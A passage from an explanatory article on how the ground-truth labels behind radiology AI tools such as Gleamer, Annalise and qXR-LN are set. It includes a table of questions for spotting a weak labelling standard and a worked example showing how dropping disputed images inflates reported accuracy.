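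Gleamer's summary usefully defines its findings, but it presents the definitions as descriptions of the images used to develop the tool, so a reader cannot tell whether the panel applied them to the test cases. The definition of a nodule has no size limit. Gleamer also combines effusion and pneumothorax into one category, "pleural space abnormality", and reports a sensitivity of 89.2% for it at the more sensitive of the tool's two cut-offs. If most of the positive cases were effusions, the tool could have missed a much larger share of pneumothoraces than that figure suggests.

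Other companies have disclosed more. The consultancy Innolitics publishes digests of clearance documents. According to its digest for Annalise Enterprise, a triage tool, at least two radiologists trained in the study protocol labeled each case, and a third took part if they disagreed. For an older pneumothorax tool, AIMI-Triage CXR PTX, Innolitics reports that three radiologists worked without seeing each other's answers, any existing report or the tool's output. Innolitics also reports that for qXR-LN, which detects nodules, five radiologists had the patients' CT scans and reports but counted only nodules visible on the radiograph. A buyer can therefore tell that the tool's sensitivity does not cover nodules visible only on CT. Each of these disclosures takes a sentence or two, so lack of space does not explain why other documents omit them.

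### Signs of a weak standard

A published study that omits a detail may still have good labels, and anyone reading it can ask its authors about the omission. The table lists the most useful questions.

| Sign | Question to ask | A reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| The number of readers is unstated | How many people labeled each image? | At least three for every image. "A panel of five" can mean that one of the five read each image |
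| The authors dropped disputed images | How many did they drop, and how did the tool perform on them? | Very few, with results both with and without them |
| The panel could see the tool's output | Had anyone run the tool before the labels were final, and could its results have reached the readers? | The authors locked the labels before running the tool |
| The labels came from clinical reports | Who or what extracted them, and did radiologists check a sample against the images? | Radiologists labeled the test images afresh |
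| There are no agreement figures | How often did the readers disagree about each finding before any discussion? | Counts for each finding, from independent first reads |

Dropping images on which the panel disagreed can substantially inflate a tool's reported accuracy. Suppose a study starts with 1,000 images, drops 150 for this reason and reports 95% accuracy on the rest. If the tool matched the panel's majority on 60% of the dropped images, its accuracy on the full set would be about 90%.

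Authors who kept each reader's first answers can fill several of these gaps after publication by reporting the agreement figures or scoring the tool on the images they excluded. If the panel saw the tool's output, new readers need to relabel those images.
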